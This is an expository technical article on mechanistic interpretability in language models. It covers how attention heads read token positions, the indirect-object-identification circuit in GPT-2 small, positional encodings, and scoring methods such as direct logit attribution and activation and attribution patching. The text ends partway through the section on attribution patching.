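# Finding the Token Positions That Attention Heads Read: Automatic, Label-Free Search for Circuits in Language Models

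## Attention heads, circuits and token positions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output by the computations inside it. In language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, the components that move information from one word of a text to another. A typical finding is that a certain head, at a certain word, copies something from a certain earlier word. Researchers have mostly made such findings by hand. They picked a kind of sentence, labeled the words that mattered in it ("subject", "second name") and searched for heads that linked the labeled words. It is much less clear whether a program can do this, and whether it can do so without the labels.

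### What a head computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives every vocabulary entry a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token (GPT-2 adds a second learned vector for the token's place in the text). Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads, then the output of an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each head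 and each MLP, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

To see what one head does, fix a position *t*. The head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_t$ by a matrix $W_Q$, which gives a query $q_t$. For every position *s* from the start of the text up to and including *t*, it also computes a key, $k_s = W_K x_s$, and a value, $v_s = W_V x_s$. The dot product of the query with each key measures how well the two match, and a softmax turns these matches into weights $A_{t,s}$ that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in those proportions and maps the result back to the width of the stream with a fourth matrix, $W_O$:

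$$h(x)_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_O W_V\,x_s,\qquad A_{t,s}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales $x$ before the head reads it. If the head at the last token puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary", then 60% of the mixture is what $W_O W_V$ extracts from the stream at "Mary".

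Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, noted that an attention head's computation splits cleanly into two parts. The weights $A$ determine which positions the head moves information from, while the product $W_O W_V$, which is the same at every position, determines what it moves. They also suspect that the residual stream at one position often holds information about tokens at other positions, which causes most of the difficulties later. By the middle layers, the vector at "went" can contain the information that the previous word was "John". A head with all its weight on "went" may be reading only that information and nothing about "went" itself.

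A head's output at position *t* can therefore change in three ways: through the query at *t*, through a key at an earlier position, or through a value there. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) treats the three as separate connections and scores each one.

### A test sentence, and what counts as a circuit

The standard example in this field is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and 124 million parameters. It is tiny by present standards, so it is relatively easy to analyze.

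They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. With accuracy that high, removing one minor head will rarely flip an answer, but it may still reduce the logit difference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) prefer the measure because of this sensitivity in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

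A circuit is a subgraph of the model, made up of chosen components and the connections between them, that is supposed to produce the behaviour. To test one, researchers switch off everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later layers that rely on its usual average, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with its mean over a set of counterfactual prompts, which differ from the original in a chosen respect. Their prompts kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names, like "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". In ordinary IOI sentences some name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would have preserved that information. Using three different names removes it while keeping the grammar.

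Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, left alone in this way, reproduces the full model. The IOI circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a version that also subtracts what the model scores with every component ablated:

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit, *N* the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 that it recovers nothing. Such numbers depend on the procedure to an uncomfortable degree. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-ran the test on the IOI circuit. When they cut individual connections rather than whole heads, and respected the circuit's token positions, the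 median score was well over 100%. When they ignored the positions and kept or removed each head everywhere at once, scores consistently fell.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven classes and named five token positions. IO is the indirect object ("Mary"), S1 is the first mention of the subject ("John"), S1+1 is the token after that ("went"), S2 is the second mention of the subject, and END is the last token ("to"), where the model must produce its answer. Each head is labeled with its layer number and head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, and 0.10 is a different head from 0.1.

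| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | Copy information about "John" one token forward |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | Signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | Produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | Lower the name movers' attention to "John" |
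| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | Copy the attended name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | Push the attended name's logit down |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | Varies among the names | Take over when the name movers are off |

In rough outline, the previous token heads store at "went" the fact that "John" came just before. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend directly to the first one, while the induction heads find "went" by matching against what the previous token heads stored there. Both groups write into the residual stream at S2 that this name is a repeat. The S-inhibition heads carry that information to END, where it alters the queries of the name movers so that, instead of spreading their attention over the names in the sentence, they put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary"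 and copy it to the output.

The circuit has 26 heads, or 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues give a much smaller figure, 1.1%, because they count head-position pairs, each of which is one head at one token. Their percentage implies prompts of about sixteen tokens and therefore about 2,300 pairs, of which the circuit needs 26. The explanation is this small mostly because it specifies the tokens at which each head matters, which a search that returns only a list of heads leaves out.

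Later researchers have treated the circuit almost as ground truth. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) calls it the canonical reference for this kind of composite circuit, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes its head classes among the tasks for AI agents that do interpretability work. The circuit serves this purpose well but imperfectly. It includes only attention heads, although the model fails at the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, so the circuit lacks something that the model uses. They acknowledge that they selected the eight backup heads using an arbitrary cut-off, an effect of 2%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which proposes a method for finding backup heads, uses those eight as its ground truth.

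Other parts have held up better. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) swapped head outputs between prompts at the last token only, and looked for the smallest set of heads that reached 0.9 on its measure of sufficiency. Three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough. No single head scored above 0.073, and the best pair reached 0.466, so a search that tries heads one at a time could miss this set.

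### Token-position features

Here, a "token-position feature" is what a head reads, through its query, key or value, at a particular token position, if it affects the output. The term has no settled meaning in the literature. Ferrando and colleagues reserve "feature" for properties of the input that a human can interpret. The definition here drops that condition because a label-free search cannot start by assuming that a label exists.

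The definition covers both the position at which a head reads and what it reads there. Attention weights only partly identify the position, and they don't identify what is read. Haklay and colleagues point out that a large attention weight may not reflect any causal connection to the output, which is why the definition requires an effect. The weights also leave out the query, which the head reads at its own position rather than the one it attends to.

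Attention weights don't show what information a head reads from a position. The S-inhibition heads put an average weight of 0.51 on S2, the second "John". From S2 they pick up the position of the *first* "John" as well as the name. Wang and colleagues could separate these token and position signals only by building special sets of sentences.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers found the same gap when studying a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their earlier method could show that the model completed a sentence with "Sally" because heads attended to an earlier "Sally". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) do not consider this a useful explanation, because it doesn't show why the heads attended to that token and not another. They instead break each attention score into interactions between query-side and key-side features.

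### Where labels can enter

"Automatic" and "without semantic labels" are separate requirements. A method is automatic if it runs without human intervention. It is free of semantic labels if no step relies on a name for the role of a word or feature, whether a person or a model supplies that name. For example, a pipeline in which one language model marks the "subject" of every sentence to help analyze another model is automatic but uses semantic labels. A method can meet one requirement and fail the other at any of four stages.

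The search starts with choosing prompts. It is automatic only if a program produces both the prompts and their counterfactuals, and label-free only if the program does so without knowing which role each word plays. The IOI sentences meet neither condition, because Wang and colleagues wrote fifteen templates for them, with slots that already label the two names. The counterfactuals matter even more. Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces a name with a random one, the question is how the model prefers the indirect object to a random name. Similarly, Miller and colleagues point out that when ablation uses zeros as replacement values, the circuit has to include the components that predict that a name comes next, but not when it uses averages over similar sentences. A program could pair up ordinary text by a rule that ignores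 meaning, but the rule would still limit what the search could find.

A result from one prompt may be a fluke, so researchers average over many prompts. This makes sense only if they know which token in one prompt corresponds to which token in another, and that is harder to work out without labels. For IOI, people picked out the five positions. Haklay and colleagues instead have a language model divide each prompt into named spans, so no person has to do it, but the method still relies on labels. A label-free method would have to match tokens by something other than their described role, such as how the model processes them. Using a single rigid template avoids the matching problem only because whoever wrote the template has already decided which positions correspond.

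Scoring is the most mechanical of the four. A program can replace the activation at each head-position pair in turn, or estimate the effect from gradients, without any information about what the sentence means. Labels come in through the choice of measure. A logit difference requires somebody to specify "Mary" as the right answer and "John" as the wrong answer to compare it with. KL divergence, an alternative already in use, needs no named answer because it measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved. However, it also registers changes that have no bearing on the choice between the two names.

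The search results still have to be interpreted. Researchers arrived at names such as "S-inhibition" by studying attention patterns and then running experiments to test a guess. Makelov and colleagues describe each IOI sentence by three attributes they chose (the IO name, the S name, and which of the two comes first), and concede that this risks missing useful features that do not fit a "human-chosen ontology". Kamath and colleagues attach descriptions to their features, but still need manual inspection to find cases where a head was kept from attending somewhere. A label-free result would consist of a head, a position, one of the three routes into the head, and either a direction in the residual stream or a group of prompts that the head treats alike. People will usually want to name such a result, and they can do so afterwards as long as the search did not depend on the name.

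## What heads read about position

The attention formula doesn't depend on distance, so a query and a key give the same dot product whether their tokens are adjacent or a page apart. A head can respond to position only if the vectors it reads contain positional information or the model's designers change the formula. GPT-2 puts this information in the vectors, using a learned position vector for each of 1,024 positions. Many later models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, change the formula instead. Heads also use positional information that nobody built in, such as which of two names came first. In the IOI circuit, this kind of information matters more than the name itself.

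### Position in the vectors

In GPT-2's first layer the residual stream contains only a token vector $e_s$ and a position vector $p_s$, so the two should be easy to separate. The key would be $W_K e_s + W_K p_s$, one part for content and one for position, if it weren't for layer normalisation. This step divides by the length of $e_s+p_s$, which depends on both. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, gets around this by approximating the length differently in each part. For a head at position *t*:

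$$k_s\approx\sqrt{D}\,\frac{W_K(e_s+p_t)}{\lVert e_s+p_t\rVert}+\sqrt{D}\,\frac{W_K(p_s-p_t)}{\sqrt{\lVert p_s\rVert^2+C^2}}$$

*D* is the width of the stream and *C* is the midpoint of the range of token vector lengths. The first term depends on which token is at *s* but not on where *s* is, and the second depends on where *s* is but not on the token there. The approximation works because token and position vectors are nearly at right angles (their cosine similarity stays below 0.15) and because the length of the position vectors changes slowly along the text. The second term is approximated more crudely, but subtracting $p_t$ keeps it small for nearby tokens, which are the ones most first-layer heads attend to.

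The softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns the sum into a product:

$$A_{t,s}\approx\frac{\pi_{t,s}\,c(x_s)}{\sum_{r\le t}\pi_{t,r}\,c(x_r)}$$

Gibson calls $\pi$ the positional kernel. It is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. The content factor *c* then raises or lowers each token's share of attention. For example, if the kernel assigns 0.02 to the token ten places back, and that token is "Mary" with a content factor three times the average, "Mary" gets about 0.06.

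For the six heads that Gibson analyzed in detail, the approximation typically put about 5% of the attention in the wrong place, compared with the true attention patterns on 100 web texts. Some kernels were concentrated on nearby tokens, some decayed slowly, and some were flat. They mostly shifted with the receiving token's position and depended only weakly on what that token was. So although GPT-2 supplies absolute positions, its first layer already uses them mainly as distances between tokens.

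The six heads have slowly decaying kernels and compute roughly a weighted average of the surrounding text. From the weights and one sample text, Gibson could predict which neurons in the first MLP respond to the kind of text, including one that is active on British rather than American spelling. The predicted and true contributions had a median correlation of 0.95. In later layers, the stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, so it is no longer a sum of two known vectors and this derivation doesn't apply.

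### Position in the formula

Rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream. It splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write the resulting score as

$$q_t^\top R^{\,s-t}k_s=\sum_{m=1}^{d/2}\big(q_t^{(m)}\big)^\top\rho(g_m)^{\,s-t}\,k_s^{(m)}$$

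where $\rho(g_m)$ is a rotation by the angle $g_m$. The absolute positions cancel and only the distance *s* − *t* remains. In the usual setting the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Moving a token three places turns the fastest pair through 172 degrees, which almost reverses its contribution. The slowest pair would need a move of roughly 31,000 tokens.

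This makes a previous-token head simple to build. All tokens get the same key in a fast pair, and the query is that key turned by one step, so after the rotation the query matches the key perfectly only one token back. Google's Gemma 7B has a head in its first layer that behaves this way and one in its last layer in which each token attends to itself. Barbero and colleagues trace such heads to the fastest pairs. But on average, Gemma's queries and keys are by far the largest in the slow pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning.

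The difference between the two designs affects how to interpret a patching experiment. In GPT-2, copying a residual stream vector from one position to another also copies the original position's vector. In a rotary model, the same operation copies the content and any position information that earlier heads have written there, but the model rotates the resulting key for its new position.

Rotary models may also violate the assumption, made in most circuit work, that a head has the same function at every position. Gibson points out that a rotary head can attend more to one token than another at even distances and do the reverse at odd distances. In principle, it could act as a duplicate token head at some positions and an induction head at others. A preliminary look at the Pythia models didn't rule this out.

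*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines positional and symbolic attention by what happens when the vectors that a head compares with its query are shuffled among the earlier positions. On a given input, the head acts positionally if the score at each position stays the same, and symbolically if the scores move with the vectors. It can do both only when it attends equally to every earlier token, since a score that depends on neither position nor content must be constant. The paper also proves that if a head is nearly positional and nearly symbolic, its scores have little variance.

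To measure this in Gemma-2 2B, they gave the model 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", asked about one of the people, and swapped blocks of the text. Heads that followed the content used slow pairs, while heads that kept attending to the same position used faster ones. The fastest pairs of all were associated with nearly uniform attention. This seems to conflict with the previous-token heads in Gemma 7B, which rely on those same pairs, but averaging over blocks of text would barely detect an offset of one token, so the two results may be compatible.

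The definition suits rotary models better than GPT-2. In GPT-2, a head gets position information only from the vectors it compares, so shuffling the vectors shuffles the positions too. Every head therefore counts as symbolic, even one that always attends to the previous token.

### Previous-token heads

The IOI circuit has two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Head 4.11 puts about a hundred times as much attention on the previous token as on all other tokens combined. The obvious explanation is that its query at position *t* matches the position vector for *t* − 1.

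Averaging the position vectors in blocks of ten tests this. Ten neighbouring tokens then share one vector, so a head that relied on exact positions should no longer be able to pick out the previous token. Yet head 4.11's attention pattern stays almost identical. The model also still completes repeated phrases correctly, and its performance only starts to break down with blocks of about 50 or 100.

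The missing information comes from the rule that tokens attend only backwards. Some early heads attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens, so the mixture they write changes from token to token, and later heads can read position from it. One can test this by keeping the position vectors unchanged and preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupts head 4.11.

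Head 2.2 finds the previous token more crudely. Near the current token, its scores rise toward later tokens. The mask removes everything after the current token, and the head also matches negatively with tokens like the current one, so the highest remaining score is usually one place back. Head 4.11 then seems to combine the outputs of 2.2 and several similar heads. Blurring the position information in the stream just before 2.2 badly damages 2.2, while the same blurring just before 4.11 has little effect. These experiments cover only a few prompts in one small model, but they show that the model can compute "one token back" over several layers rather than receive it with the input.

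Learned features show a similar pattern. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a larger learned set. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a report on a two-week project, applied autoencoders to the queries and keys of previous-token heads. In a two-layer model without MLPs, on texts of 128 tokens, nearly every feature corresponded to a single position, and together the features covered more than 120 of the 128 positions. The query feature for position 40 strongly matched the key feature for position 39, as it should in a previous-token head. A few features corresponded to tokens instead, such as one for word beginnings like "scr" and "bl".

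The same method gave blurrier features for head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, each spread over ten to twenty positions. Together they still rebuilt the attention pattern reasonably well, but changing the number of features from 128 to 16,384 didn't sharpen them. This would be expected if the head doesn't use exact positions, but training could also have failed to find sharper features. The project did not settle whether they exist.

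In another GPT-2 circuit, position information from the mask affects the answer. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied prompts like "The Chief Executive Officer (", which the model should continue with "CEO". They found a circuit of eight heads. The most important, 8.11, attends to the capital letter that should be written next. For the second and third letters, the head can use the letters already written to find the right capital. No letters have been written before the first, so the head has to find the first of the three capitals by position.

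They swapped the position vectors of the first and third capitals, and 8.11's attention hardly changed. A token's attention to the beginning-of-text token also gives a rough measure of position. It generally falls as a text goes on, because later tokens divide their attention among more predecessors. When they swapped the first and third capitals' attention weights on this token, in the earlier heads where this had a noticeable effect, 8.11's attention shifted considerably. Swapping both the weights and the position vectors changed the average first-letter prediction from the first letter to the third. Swaps between closer capitals had almost no effect, so the signal is coarse. Even so, an automatic search that edits only the position vectors would miss this head's use of position.

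### First name, second name

Token counts are an inconvenient way to locate words in a sentence, because words take different numbers of tokens. In GPT-2, "Alexander" is one token and "Neel" is two, so the previous word may be one, two or three tokens back. It would be useful for a model to track words or names by their order. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, a write-up of a few hours of experiments, looked for this kind of tracking in GPT-2 small.

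Each prompt had a fixed opening of 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input, had to predict from the residual stream after layer 3 which of the seven words had just ended. The third token after the opening could end the first, second or third word, so absolute position alone doesn't give the answer. Even among tokens at the same absolute position, the probe's guesses leaned clearly toward the right word. It did well on the first few words and much worse on later ones.

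The evidence is suggestive at best, as the write-up stresses. The write-up gives no accuracy figure, and the data didn't balance absolute position across the seven classes. The probe could also have used a shortcut. If a word's last token starts with a space, that token is the whole word, which makes a higher word number more likely at a given position. Most importantly, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found.

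The causal evidence comes from the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals that affect where the name movers attend. The token signal carries the name "John" and makes the name movers avoid attending to that name wherever it appears. They also avoid attending to the position of the first "John", whatever name is there, because the position signal carries that location.

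Both signals point away from "John" in an ordinary IOI sentence, so measurements on ordinary sentences can't separate them. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote sentences in which the signals conflict. They ran the model on the original sentence, replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with those from an altered sentence, and recomputed everything downstream. Using a random pair of names removes the useful token signal but keeps the arrangement. Swapping the first two names keeps the repeated name the same but moves its first mention. Making "Mary" the giver inverts both signals. Combining these changes gives six cases. In the table, the names in the altered sentences are examples, and the logit difference is always the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" in the original sentence.

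| Sentence supplying the S-inhibition outputs | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave… | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave… | Original | Random | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave… | Original | Inverted | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave… | Inverted | Original | −0.99 |
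| When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave… | Inverted | Random | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave… | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

Inverting only the token signal halves the model's preference for "Mary", whereas inverting only the position signal makes it prefer "John". The two effects nearly add up. If $S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name, then

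$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,S_{pos}+0.99\,S_{tok}$$

with an average error of 7% of the original value. The position signal thus has more than twice the weight of the token signal. The formula comes out too low in all six cases, by between 0.14 and 0.45, so there seems to be a small preference for "Mary" that doesn't depend on either signal.

The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from the duplicate token and induction heads, which write at the second "John". Replacing these heads' outputs with ones that carried an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Replacing them with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same places produced less than 8%. These heads therefore supply the position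 signal and almost none of the token signal, which presumably comes directly from the second "John".

What the position signal encodes is less certain. Wang and colleagues expect it to be mostly the distance between the two "John"s. It isn't absolute position, since the logit difference was 3.57, against 3.56 before, when the S-inhibition outputs came from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance. But exchanging "Mary" and "John" changes both the distance and which name came first, so the six sentences can't show which of the two the signal encodes either.

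*Tiny Mech Interp Projects* favours the view that the signal encodes the names' order. It reports, crediting Alexandre Variengien, one of the IOI researchers, that the signal still works when patched between templates whose names are at different absolute positions. This would rule out distance only if the gap between the two "John"s also differed. Encoding order would also take less information, since recording whether a name came first or second takes one bit, while identifying one of the 100 first names in the IOI data takes nearly seven.

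*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* also briefly examines name mover 9.9, which receives the signal. The strongest query feature at the final "to" responds when first names have occurred earlier, and the strongest key feature at "Mary" responds to first names. This pair also matches both "John"s, so it explains why the head attends to names but not why it prefers "Mary". The fourth and fifth strongest query features looked positional and might help explain that preference, but the paper reports no test of this.

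A model can also use either order or identity to track which things belong together. Suppose a prompt lists several boxes and their contents, then asks which box holds the jam. The model can retrieve the second box because jam was in the second group, or it can look for the group that contains "jam". *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes position as the prevailing explanation and proposes two additional mechanisms. The lexical mechanism uses the identity of the queried item, and the reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer token itself. The lexical mechanism can't work if the answer comes before the queried item in its group, because the model has already processed the answer when it reaches the item. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovered separate subspaces for order and identity in the heads' query-key space, then edited the keys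 in one subspace, the other or both.

In a small model trained for a single task, order can replace identity altogether. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, trained a four-layer transformer on puzzles in which invented symbols stand for colours and functions rearrange them. If B means blue and D means pink, the example "B S D = pink blue pink" defines S as "third symbol, first symbol, third symbol". The model's heads label each colour in the example with the place of its matching symbol, label the symbols in the new question with their places, and match the two sets of labels. If A means red, "A S B" becomes "blue red blue". The model solved 94% of puzzles that it had not seen. Language models may not separate place from identity as cleanly, since this task practically requires that separation.

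### What a patch can separate

The IOI table shows how much the choice of counterfactual can matter. The same four heads at the same token have an effect of 1.78 when only the name signal is inverted, 4.54 when only the position signal is, and 6.71 when both are. The last number alone would not reveal that position accounts for most of the effect. The three-name sentences that Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit also remove both the name to avoid and the place to avoid, so a large drop in the logit difference could come from either.

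To tell the token signal from the position signal, a program has to vary them one at a time. It can remove the token signal without labels, at least for sentences like these, by replacing every occurrence of a token with the same other token. This keeps the pattern of repetition, and the program doesn't need to know that the token is a name. Moving a token while preserving everything else is harder. Exchanging "Mary" and "John" gives a normal sentence, but exchanging "Mary" and "went" doesn't, and a program that can't recognize which tokens are interchangeable will mostly make exchanges like the second. Swap graphs recover the position signal without such edits by comparing what a head does across many existing prompts.

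## Screening heads by their effect on the logits

Besides a good counterfactual prompt, a search needs a numerical score for what each head does, so that the few heads worth studying rank at the top. GPT-2 small has about 2,300 head-position pairs on an IOI sentence, and a large model has millions on a long text. Most of the usual scores measure how much a head changes the logits. They differ enormously in how much compute they need, and they miss different heads.

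### Direct logit attribution

Because the logits are a sum over heads and MLPs, the simplest score is a head's own term in that sum. For IOI, let $u$ be the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". If a head writes $h(x)_t$ at the last token, its direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$\frac{u\cdot h(x)_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the number by which the final normalisation step divides the residual stream. This is direct logit attribution. It takes one forward pass for all the heads together, since that pass already produces every head's output.

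In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied it to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads, to find out how the model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They scored each component by how far it raised the logit of the right letter above the average for A, B, C and D. This score leaves out components that raise all four letters equally, including those that detect that the answer should be a letter. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the positive contributions, and patching those 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

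The formula treats $\sigma_t$ as a constant, although removing a head would change it slightly. Lieberum and colleagues found that the change was small for most components. Setting the outputs of the last few layers to zero can change $\sigma_t$ a lot, because those layers make up most of the final vector.

More seriously, the score leaves out any effect a head has through other heads. The prediction depends only on the residual stream at END. In the IOI circuit, head 2.2 acts at "went", so its direct effect on the prediction is exactly zero. The same is true of all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, which are active at S1+1 or S2. The S-inhibition heads write at END, but they affect the prediction mainly by changing the name movers' queries. Screening by direct effect therefore finds the last heads in a circuit but misses most of the earlier heads they depend on.

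Chinchilla has a similar case. When Lieberum and colleagues patched each of the 45 components separately, head 18 of layer 24 had a far larger total effect than its direct effect suggested. The head moves information from the text of the right answer to the last token, where the heads that output the letter use it in their queries. Its direct effect was just large enough to put it on the list. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers have no satisfying explanation, but suspect that later layers may reduce overconfident logits.

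### Splitting the direct effect by source position

A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its direct effect splits in the same way. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, derive the split for a single logit and for the difference between two. Without the bias terms, and with the first normalisation again left out, it is

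$$\frac{u\cdot h(x)_t}{\sigma_t}=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,c_s,\qquad c_s=\frac{u\cdot W_OW_V\,x_s}{\sigma_t}$$

The number $c_s$ is how much the head would change the logit difference if it put all its attention on position *s*.

Suppose a head at END puts 0.7 of its attention on IO, 0.2 on S1 and 0.1 elsewhere. It copies names, so $c_s$ is +3 at "Mary", −3 at "John" and 0 at the other words. Its direct effect is

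$$0.7\times 3+0.2\times(-3)+0.1\times 0=2.1-0.6=1.5$$

The total alone would not show that the head also raises the logit of "John" through S1. If the head attended equally to both names, the total would be zero and the head would drop off the list, even though it copies both names strongly.

The same arithmetic shows how direct attribution credits the wrong head. Suppose the name mover's attention would be 0.4 on IO and 0.5 on S1 without the S-inhibition heads. The name mover would then contribute 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, slightly favouring "John". The S-inhibition heads are responsible for the difference of 1.8, but direct attribution credits the name mover with all of its original contribution of 1.5. The name mover's copying doesn't depend on the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues passed the vectors at name tokens through the name movers' value and output matrices, and the name was among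 the top five resulting tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The split assigns credit to residual stream positions, each of which mixes several words. Ferrando and colleagues try to trace this credit back to the individual words. If a word makes up half of the vector at a position that adds 10 to a logit, and a quarter of the vector at another position that adds 4, the word gets 5 + 1 = 6. To estimate these proportions, they assume that each vector is a weighted average of the vectors in the layer below.

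In GPT-2 small, their method traces the preference for "has" over "have" after "A report about the Impressionists" to the word "report". Correcting for mixing helped most when the relevant word was far from the prediction. But they measured success by agreement with the words that a grammatical rule picks out. That rule is a source of labels, and a model could choose the right verb form in some other way.

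### Ablation and activation patching

To measure a head's full effect, one has to change its output and run the rest of the model again. If $n$ is the output of a head at one position and $m$ is the logit difference, the score is

$$I(n)=m(x\mid n\leftarrow n')-m(x)$$

where $n'$ is the replacement. This takes one forward pass for every head-position pair on every prompt, plus the passes that supply the replacements. A full sweep of GPT-2 small on a single IOI sentence therefore needs about 2,300 passes.

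Zero ablation sets $n'$ to zero. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy, so they used mean ablation, which sets $n'$ to the average over their three-name sentences. They averaged only within a template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Resampling ablation takes $n'$ from one other prompt. Unlike a zero or a mean, this value is one the model really produces, but it also adds information from the other prompt. If that prompt's answer is "Anna", the patched head promotes "Anna" instead of "Mary".

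Activation patching is the same operation with a deliberately chosen partner prompt. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda pairs "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version in which Mary gives the bag. He runs the second prompt, replaces the residual stream at one layer and position with that from the first, and measures how far the answer moves from "John" to "Mary". In the early layers, only the vector at the second mention of the giver has an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the effect moves to the last token without passing through the words in between.

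Patching an activation from the original prompt into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Patching from the altered prompt into the original tests whether the original activation is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, each passes the first test but fails the second, because the other head still produces the answer. If the model needs both heads, each fails the first test but passes the second. A sweep that patches one head at a time in only one direction will miss the heads in one of these cases.

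### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Thousands of forward passes are affordable for GPT-2 small but not for a model like Chinchilla, which has 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces them with a linear estimate:

$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\Big|_{x}$$

The first factor is how far the activation would move, and the second is how steeply the logit difference changes as it moves. Two forward passes give the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. On a 100-token prompt, patching each pair of head and position separately takes 120,000 forward passes, while the estimate takes about as much compute as four, a 30,000-fold reduction.

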